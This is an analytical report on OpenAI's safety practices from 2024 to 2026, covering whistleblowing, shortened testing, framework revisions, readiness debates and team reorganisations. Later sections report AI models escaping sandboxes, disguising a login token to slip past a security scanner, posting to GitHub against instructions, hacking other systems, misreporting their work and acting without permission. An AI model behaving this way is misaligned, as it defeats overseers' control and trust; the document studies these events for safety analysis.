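The open letter that Kokotajlo helped organise appeared on 4 June 2024. Five of its thirteen signatories still worked at an AI company. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories wanted employees to be free to speak up if a company broke a rule, but they did not accuse any company of breaking a particular one.

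*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made four requests of companies. The first was to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to use vested equity to punish it. The second was to give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. The third was to let staff take concerns to the public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

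OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. She neither accepted nor rejected any of the four requests. OpenAI had already partly met the first by releasing most former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. It had also partly met the second by creating an anonymous hotline for employees, which Platformer noted.

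Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, gave a fuller answer, speaking for himself. He accepted that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but thought the fourth request would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He wrote that AI companies had always let employees talk publicly about the dangers of AGI as long as they kept confidential information to themselves, and that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they broke that understanding. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, writing that her colleagues included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

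Achiam overstated what the signatories wanted, since they agreed that staff should first use an anonymous internal process if an adequate one existed. But they did not say who would decide whether that process had failed, and an employee who lost an argument could easily conclude that it had. Even thezvi, who sympathised with the signatories, thought the fourth request went too far.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, gave a more concrete reason for it. He called OpenAI's Preparedness Framework well drafted and thorough, but said the teams applying it might have little recourse if the company gave them too little time. The Washington Post reported a very similar case the following month.

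### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Kokotajlo made one specific charge in the press. He said Microsoft had tried out an early GPT-4 in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft had described the board in 2023. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release or later deployment, and they had used those procedures for GPT-4.

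Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, which also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey also says the joint committee had not approved the test. Kokotajlo was right, although his charge had looked weak in June 2024 because he offered no document and Microsoft flatly contradicted him.

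If OpenAI did advise against the test, its staff acted properly beforehand, but its conduct afterwards looks worse. The New Yorker reported that an employee took Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI, aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes Hilton, who was at OpenAI then, as saying the breach "just was kind of completely ignored".

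Madhyamam says that OpenAI's leaders did not know about the test when it happened, which might excuse Altman's silence if nobody had told him by the meeting. But Hagey describes a second failure to inform the directors properly. In winter 2022, Altman told them the joint committee had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

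The Indian test matters because, as Rosie Campbell said in court, it is important to set precedents while models are still weak. When Microsoft wanted to run a test, it skipped the review it had helped design.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He told his story on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, and thezvi summarised it. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its algorithmic secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from spies, particularly those working for the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He said human resources gave him an official warning for doing so, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again.

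OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. Months earlier, he had sent a brainstorming document to outside researchers, and he said he had first removed anything confidential. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028. He thought this was absurd because the Superalignment team had a public four-year deadline that fell in 2027. The company also said he had not been forthcoming when it investigated. He replied that he couldn't remember everyone he had sent the document to, but OpenAI could easily look it up.

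He had two other possible reasons to think he was unpopular with management. He had not signed the November 2023 employee letter demanding that the board resign, and during the investigation he faced questions about the Superalignment team's loyalty to the company. Like Kokotajlo, he gave up money so that he could speak freely. He turned down nearly a million dollars in equity because he would have had to sign OpenAI's exit papers to get it.

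OpenAI later said that it disagreed with Aschenbrenner's account of its work. He had accused the company of having poor security and, separately, of punishing him for telling the board so in a memo. Either accusation could be true without the other. For example, OpenAI could have had good security and still have dismissed him for the memo.

The record of the security incident, including the dates of any fixes, would help settle the first accusation. The written warning, the investigators' notes and the shared document would help settle the second. Employers rarely publish such papers about a former employee and have ordinary legal reasons not to.

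The safety review that OpenAI's board completed in September 2024 gives Aschenbrenner some indirect support, because its most specific recommendations were about security. Five months after he left, OpenAI's directors therefore agreed that the company's defences needed work. They may have thought the gaps much smaller than he did, and the recommendations have no bearing on why OpenAI dismissed him.

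### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to use the Preparedness Framework, which it had adopted the previous December. In July the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, cited three anonymous people familiar with the matter who said testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them told the Post, "We basically failed at the process," and said the company had sent launch party invitations before the tests began.

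A current member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, defended the testing to the Post. He said that when it became clear in April that time would be short, he went to company leaders, including Mira Murati, and they agreed on a fallback. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to start as soon as the model was ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results, that it would have little time to study them.

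The same employee said a week was enough to complete the tests, but he conceded that the schedule had been "squeezed" and was "just not the best way to do it". He said the team had since told itself not to do it again. Held, speaking for the company, denied that OpenAI had cut corners, though she said the launch had been stressful. She said the company had withheld some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

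Both sides therefore agreed on the length of the tests, the pressure and the launch date. Many of the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new procedure as an afterthought the first time it mattered.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers, speaking 45 languages between them, had access to versions of the model from early March until late June. Outside testing therefore began well before the week described in the Post and continued until about six weeks after the launch. Some of the late work may have concerned features that OpenAI had held back, in which case it was sensible to continue. OpenAI published the system card, with the framework's risk ratings, on 8 August, when people had already been using the model for twelve weeks.

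### From six months to a few days

Held had promised more time, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its own staff and outside groups only days to test new models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months, TechBriefly (2025) noted in its account of the report. For o3, a new model that reasons at length before answering, some testers had less than a week. One of them called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster".

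Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said that automation had made its testing more efficient, according to The Decoder. A company spokesperson told the journalist behind Obsolete that OpenAI's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and that it was not very fair to call the testing reduced.

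Heidecke answered that fewer days did not mean worse testing. That is possible, since a program that puts thousands of questions to a model overnight can replace weeks of work by hand. But he did not say that the testers had the dates wrong, and if the eight people were right about the schedule, OpenAI had not given testers the extra time it promised after GPT-4o.

The Financial Times raised two further problems that more automation would not obviously fix. One was that OpenAI sometimes tested a "checkpoint", an intermediate version of a model that it then kept developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models. Testing a checkpoint gives testers more time before a launch, which the GPT-4o team had lacked, but they have to trust that the last changes to the model did not matter.

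The other problem concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a particular subject. Fine-tuning may make a model that seems harmless in ordinary use much more capable in biology, so OpenAI had promised to test specially fine-tuned versions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, weaker models. The Decoder found that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for anything newer.

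Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI published a new version of the Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was glad overall that it had been updated, but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped the promise to test fine-tuned models. Dropping the promise was a bad way to resolve an accusation of missing tests, because OpenAI could then truthfully say it ran every test its framework required without having run the ones its critics were asking about.

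### Finishing the tests and finding the problems

A company can run every planned test and still leave testers too little time to discover something nobody thought to test for. A week may be enough for a test with known answers and a pass mark, but people exploring a model for unexpected abilities do not know beforehand how long they will need.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers have a one-in-eight chance each week of noticing a particular dangerous ability. On average it would take them eight weeks, roughly the two months that passed with GPT-4. Over 26 weeks, their chance of finding it would be about 97 percent. If automation let them do five weeks' work in one, their chance in a single week would rise to about 49 percent, which would be a great improvement but would still mean missing the problem about half the time.

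This is partly unfair to OpenAI, because testers learn. Once they had found GPT-4's worrying abilities, they could check the next model for them within hours. A company that tests many similar models should get faster at it. This argument is weaker for a new kind of model, and OpenAI itself wrote that April that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

The distinction also explains most of the disagreement about GPT-4o. The preparedness team could have completed the required tests in a week, as its employee said, and still have had too little time to learn much, as the three people who complained said. The fallback plan would have helped only if the tests had found something alarming. An outsider judging whether the tests were good enough would want to know what problems turned up after the launch and whether another month of testing would have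 caught them.

Outsiders have often had to wait for even basic safety test results. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was "not a frontier model". A former employee told Obsolete that even inside the company, details of safety procedures were "very siloed", which made it hard to know what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises.

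### What the Preparedness Framework requires

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI gave each model a risk score after adding safeguards and could release it only if the score was "medium" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that rule and lets OpenAI release a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

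| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | It automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or carries out novel attacks when given only a broad goal |
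| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | It fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches High in any area needs strong security controls while OpenAI is developing it. In biology and cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before customers get it. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI has to stop further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be enough.

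The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. To keep up with more frequent releases, the framework relies on "scalable evaluations", with occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests still work. This is close to Heidecke's argument, which the deeper studies would make convincing.

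Outside opinion of the revised Preparedness Framework was divided. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised its clearer risk categories and greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also praised the new version's organisation and its emphasis on misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that the framework generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This is the framework's main weakness, because two people can read "sufficiently minimize" and reach opposite decisions about the same model, and a launch deadline is likely to make someone accept weaker evidence.

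OpenAI had also written in 2025 that a model able to get around its sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. Yet fifteen months later, OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors, one of the obvious precautions, on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it did, making Astra the first model the company had placed at that level. The company's pause in training and testing that summer is some evidence that the framework can delay its work. But it restarted its largest training run four days before it announced the Critical rating. To check whether OpenAI followed its own rule, an auditor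 would need to know which model that run was for and when the company settled on the safeguards it considered sufficient.

In May 2026, OpenAI called its Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks while introducing a separate document to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

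## Miles Brundage and whether readiness can be judged in advance

An auditor could check whether OpenAI ran its planned tests on GPT-4o, but it is harder to judge whether the company is ready for a system that nobody has built. Miles Brundage gave his answer when he announced his resignation on 23 October 2024. He had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, most recently as its senior adviser for AGI readiness.

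### What Brundage wrote

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. Being ready for AGI was his shorthand for "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". He thought the term AGI encouraged people to imagine a single threshold, and his team had been working on a scale of levels instead.

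Brundage's definition of readiness covers both OpenAI's ability to handle powerful systems and the world's ability to manage them, including by regulating OpenAI. But he did not say how safe a company would have to be to count as ready, or at which level of capability.

Brundage also distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time. He did not say whether OpenAI was on track, writing that this depended on how its safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed its incentives, what AI turned out to be able to do and how hard safety proved to be. He thought recent appointments to the board were a step in the right direction, but considered the remaining gaps large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

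This was milder than Leike's criticism that OpenAI was not on the right trajectory. Brundage still recommended the company as a place to work. He said he was leaving because he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and had already told executives and the board what gaps he saw. He did not list those gaps in the essay, though they would have been the best evidence for his verdict.

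Brundage added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find the statement controversial. He had some grounds for this, since he thanked Altman and Jason Kwon, among others, for comments on drafts, though commenting on a draft doesn't mean endorsing it. Altman has since said something similar, warning by September 2026 that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The statement was also easy to accept in 2024 because nobody had built AGI, so a leader could agree that the company wasn't ready for it without admitting that preparations were late.

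OpenAI's public response to Brundage did not address readiness. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that a spokesperson said the company was "excited to learn from his work" and confident that he would raise the quality of policymaking. OpenAI was closing the team he led, and it also offered him funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones. It would have no right to review his work before publication. Brundage worried about his independence and had not decided whether to accept.

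### OpenAI's case for learning from each model

OpenAI explained its thinking more fully in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, though it did not present the document as a reply to Brundage. The company wrote that it used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers can only practise for the moment by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It therefore thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

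Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, had made a similar argument that January, speaking for himself. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicted that AI would reach AGI-level technical abilities within two to four years and would largely be a scaled-up version of current models. If so, much of what researchers learn from today's models will still apply. He expected no "AGI moment" and thought people might recognise AGI only in retrospect, as they do with recessions. In September he responded to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would kill everyone. He wrote in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that if progress is continuous, "we have more than one chance to get it right".

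Together, these ideas could form a strong reply to Brundage. If capabilities grow gradually, each model is only somewhat stronger than the last. If failures appear in weaker models first, developers see them while the harm is still small. And if developers need real models to build safeguards, nobody can finish the safeguards before those models exist. A critic who complained in 2024 that OpenAI had no adequate safeguards for AGI would then be blaming it for not doing something nobody could do yet.

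Neither OpenAI nor Barak went that far. OpenAI called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones and wrote that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. Barak wrote that some safety work "can't wait till AGI".

A company that gives this reply also contradicts itself if its safety plan relies on experience with current systems. That experience will be poor preparation if future systems are too different for anyone to judge readiness now. If future systems will closely resemble current ones, then today's failures are good evidence about how ready the company is likely to be.

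Barak avoided this inconsistency. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he judged that alignment was improving but not enough to match the rising stakes, and that "society is not ready for AI". He believed in gradual progress but still reached a conclusion close to Brundage's. He called society's lack of readiness perhaps the best argument for pausing AI development, but he thought a pause was impractical and doubted that governments would use the time wisely.

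### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI gave GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, as its example of its old, overcautious approach. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs before it drifted into nonsense. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse and let a few news organisations try a demo. It later released a partial version and, some months after that, the full model. Many academics at the time thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

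Brundage had been closely involved in discussions about the GPT-2 release. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that he praised most of the March 2025 document but accused OpenAI of rewriting this part of its history. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He said none of that caution came from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He was more worried that the passage seemed to set up a burden of proof under which people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to hold back a model, and the company would otherwise "just keep shipping".

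OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Brundage was right about the sequence of events, since a staged release is very close to what OpenAI now recommends. It is harder to establish what people at the company were thinking. Several of them may have had different reasons, and emails from 2019 would be better evidence than anyone's recollection six years later.

OpenAI can fairly argue from GPT-2 that predictions made before a release can be badly wrong, because the feared misuse did not happen. But the blogger thezvi pointed out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that this was obvious only in hindsight. Critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the full model at once, but OpenAI could not have recalled it once anyone could download it. Releasing it in stages let OpenAI find out whether the fears were justified while it could still withhold the full model.

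Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 5 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm, and that a few months' delay would prevent this but cause 2 units of harm itself. Releasing the model immediately causes 5 units of harm on average, so the company should wait. Nineteen times out of twenty, the model will turn out to be harmless and the delay will look silly. A single harmless model therefore can't show that waiting was a mistake.

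### Whether progress is gradual enough

Barak cited METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and said this length roughly quadruples every year. The trend looks smooth over several years, but a safety team has to deal with the step from one model to the next. At that rate, a model released three months after its predecessor can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long, and one released two years after it can handle tasks 16 times as long.

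Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often, with minor changes each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one another.

Gradual growth in an ability can also abruptly change what a model does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company trained to work on its own for long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up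 on that part of the task, so the sandbox had been good enough until OpenAI ran a more persistent model in it.

Alignment can get worse between versions too. Barak wrote in March 2026 that models had become better aligned as they became more capable, across several measures. That September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI caught the problem in internal testing, which counts in favour of going step by step. But a prediction of this model's behaviour based on Barak's trend would have been wrong.

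### Whether failures come early enough

Some of Barak's critics accept that progress may be gradual and still think developers will get only one real test. One of them, commenting under his *non-review*, described a period when developers can observe failures and learn from them, followed by one when "failure kills the observer". On this view, safety methods developed in the first period have to work in the second without a trial run, however slowly AI moves between them.

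Another commenter quoted an analogy from the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In it, someone thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of a country might first try him as the mock dictator of a town. Bob's good behaviour there would prove little, because the townspeople could still stop him.

Barak replied that there would be many generations of Bobs, each with more real responsibility than the last. He thought it very unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. If things ended badly, he expected it to be because developers "had many shots and missed them all".

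A further comment made the objection more precise. Suppose AI systems can reliably hide bad intentions above some level of ability, X, but can take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then catch and study deceptive systems only below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The systems they catch may also differ from the ones that are good at hiding.

Barak had already explained, in reply to someone else, why he doubted this kind of scenario. He argued that a model would have to care only about taking over, and identify with its successors so strongly that it would wait several generations for one of them to act. He expected any tendency to act covertly to change gradually, so that researchers would notice it well before superintelligence. No record that OpenAI holds today could settle this disagreement, because it is about what future AI systems will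 want, but researchers can watch for early signs. In March 2026 Barak wrote that models did not show very significant scheming, which allowed developers to use some models to monitor others. He warned that if this changed, even measuring alignment would become hard.

The events of summer 2026 fit Barak's prediction that milder failures would come first. OpenAI saw its long-running model get around a sandbox, paused access to the model, and restored limited access several weeks before 20 July. The attack on Hugging Face came in July.

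But OpenAI did not apply the lesson widely enough. Although it had added better monitoring when it let staff use the long-running model again, its reasoning monitors were not running during the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it ran those tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. Early failures make a company safer only if it looks for the same weakness everywhere else it runs its models.

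### What has to wait for real models

OpenAI's experience with the long-running model is good evidence that developers can't design every safeguard in advance. In one case, a security scanner stopped the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and later put them back together to use it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The company also turned the failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them behaved more safely in use. When it replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

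Other preparations have to come first. Barak pointed out in *Six Thoughts* that better ways of finding software flaws would be of little use if companies had no system for securely updating people's devices. People can also take decades to act on a warning. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a widely used method of checking that data has not changed, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

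Some parts of readiness can therefore be judged early, at least in part.

| Part of readiness | What an assessor can check now | What nobody knows until a stronger model exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Who can reach the model weights, and how long planned upgrades will take | Whether the model will find its own way out |
| Staffing | Whether safety teams have the people and compute they asked for | Whether their research will succeed |
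| Monitoring | How much training, testing and internal use the monitors cover | Whether the model will learn to evade them |
| Stopping rules | Which results trigger a stop, and who can order one | Whether the tests will detect the dangerous ability |
| Alignment | How often current models deceive people or exceed their authority | Whether current methods will keep working |

An assessor can use the middle column to estimate whether a company is on track. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point in Barak's forecast of two to four years, a company whose remaining preparations need three years has an even chance of being late. Its leaders can't know whether they will be ready, but they know enough to hire more people or slow down.

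Stopping rules are especially useful because a company can write them without knowing which model will trigger them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi argued that releasing models step by step makes sense only if the company also uses what it learns to decide when to stop. OpenAI's own policy depends on being able to do some of this in advance. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company focused on safeguards it expected future, more capable models to need. In September 2026, Astra reached a danger level that OpenAI had defined more than a year earlier.

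### Models that stay inside the company

Brundage wrote in his 2024 essay that there wasn't a large gap between what AI companies had in their labs and what the public could use. Outsiders could therefore get a fair idea of what OpenAI was dealing with by trying its products. In a farewell message to his colleagues, though, he predicted that decisions about using models internally would become increasingly important.

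Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The same long-running model later got around its sandbox while only a limited group inside OpenAI was using it.

OpenAI defended its handling of the model as iterative deployment. It had started with limited access, noticed the problems, paused, and fixed them before restoring access. thezvi had argued similarly in 2025 that a company can responsibly move faster with closed deployment because it has better options if something goes wrong.

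But in March 2025 OpenAI had also defended iterative deployment by saying that it gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from AI. Keeping a model inside the company does little for either, and governments and independent researchers can't prepare for a model they don't know about. OpenAI still learns about the risks, though probably less than it would from millions of customers using the model in ways its staff hadn't thought of.

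Internal models also weaken the claim that nobody can judge readiness yet. Once a company is running a powerful model, its leaders can no longer say they don't know what such a system will be like. They can test their safeguards on it, even if outsiders still have to guess.

Keeping a model internal also doesn't confine its effects to the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other people working on the benchmark had already seen the model's method, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. That did little harm, but the effects on Hugging Face were worse.

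OpenAI has since moved towards judging safety before it goes ahead. In late September 2026 it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. Beaumont reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further by proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a full, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because AI becomes more complex in new ways at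 each level of capability. The company was still working on a framework, but the proposal would put the burden of proof on the developer, where Brundage had wanted it in the argument over GPT-2.

In its October policy paper, OpenAI also applied the iterative approach to law. It urged governments to establish agreed safeguards immediately and strengthen them as they learned more, and wanted companies and governments to control the pace of development so that "safety keeps pace with capabilities". In its November statement on managing risk, OpenAI described testing alignment and closely monitoring behaviour when its own staff use a model, then protecting against misuse and misalignment at scale once customers have it. OpenAI still expects to learn from each model, but now says safeguards must be in place long before the public gets access.

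## Whether OpenAI ended its safety teams or spread their work

OpenAI has repeatedly moved the people who build the safeguards it now says must be ready before a launch. Between May 2024 and February 2026, it closed three teams that were preparing for AGI. In July 2026, it put its safety teams under a research executive. Critics took each change as a sign that OpenAI was winding down its safety work. OpenAI has answered that the work continues in other teams, closer to the people who build the models.

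### The four reorganisations

The Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, had about 20 people in the summer of 2023. When Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its wider research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment work. Leike joined Anthropic that month, and Schulman followed in August. Schulman said that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment.

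Kokotajlo gave a bleaker account in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), estimating that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that 16 remained. He had already left the company, so he may have missed new recruits. But if he was roughly right, integration can't explain the drop, because people who move to another team still work for the company.

The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI, closed when Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024. In its statement about his departure, OpenAI praised his work but gave no reason for closing the team. Some of the team's work went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, but Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. He wrote in his resignation essay that he was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to the new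 Mission Alignment team.

Altman had put Achiam in charge of Mission Alignment a month earlier. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved Mission Alignment's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". Any of Brundage's projects still running there had to move again, about sixteen months after their first move. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, described the change as part of a wider integration of safety and mission work into research and product teams.

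How much this mattered depends on what the team did. Data Phoenix wrote that OpenAI formed it to help explain the company's mission, and the effects of AI, to employees and the public. Other teams can do that without much loss. But according to Data Phoenix, the team was also supposed to make sure the company's internal operations were consistent with its mission. That job is harder to divide among other teams, because someone who reports to a product manager is badly placed to tell the company's leaders that its products no longer fit the mission.

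The change in July 2026 affected more of the company's everyday safety work. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving after two years as head of safety systems, and that Saachi Jain would fill in until OpenAI found a permanent replacement.

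Chen wrote that the demands on safety kept increasing because OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. This is a reasonable argument for integration. A separate team that gets a model shortly before launch may have only a week to test it, as happened with GPT-4o. Safety staff who work beside the people training a model can test early versions and get problems fixed before anyone sets a launch date.

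*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article that quoted Chen's memo, objected that Glaese reports to Chen. The executive in charge of producing new models therefore also manages the person in charge of judging whether they are safe. Chen's reason for the change strengthens this objection, because the faster OpenAI trains and releases models, the more often its safety staff may need to ask for a delay, and the more tempted their managers will be to refuse.

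### The leaders who left in 2026

Heidecke had worked at OpenAI since 2021, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left in July. By mid-August, Achiam had left too, and so had Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, after less than a year at the company. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed all four and quoted no complaint about safety from any of them. Gizmodo joked that OpenAI keeps losing its safety leaders.

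An anonymous source told Axios that people saw the summer's departures as "a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". The article was mostly about business executives, so the source may not have meant the safety leaders. If the source also meant them, OpenAI may have wanted better managers, and their departures would be weak evidence of how much it valued safety work.

It's hard to learn much from quiet departures, because a safety leader who has lost an argument about authority may say nothing, and so may one who is tired or has a better offer. Whatever the reasons for it, the turnover still caused problems. Axios cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation when it emerged that those models had escaped their sandboxes and hacked other companies' systems. Jain was then the interim head of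 safety systems, and a temporary head usually finds it harder to oppose senior colleagues.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, protested after leaving by writing in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. The comparison suggests a way around the argument over how OpenAI organises its safety work, because a nuclear regulator can shut down a plant regardless of how its owner has arranged the reporting lines.

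### What witnesses said under oath

Several people who knew these teams testified before a jury in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever, who called Superalignment's work the most important at OpenAI for the long term, had prepared a report for other directors before they dismissed Altman in November 2023. The report accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a California news site. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, was helping to lead the Superalignment team at the time, so having a separate team with a co-founder in charge had evidently not been enough to reassure him.

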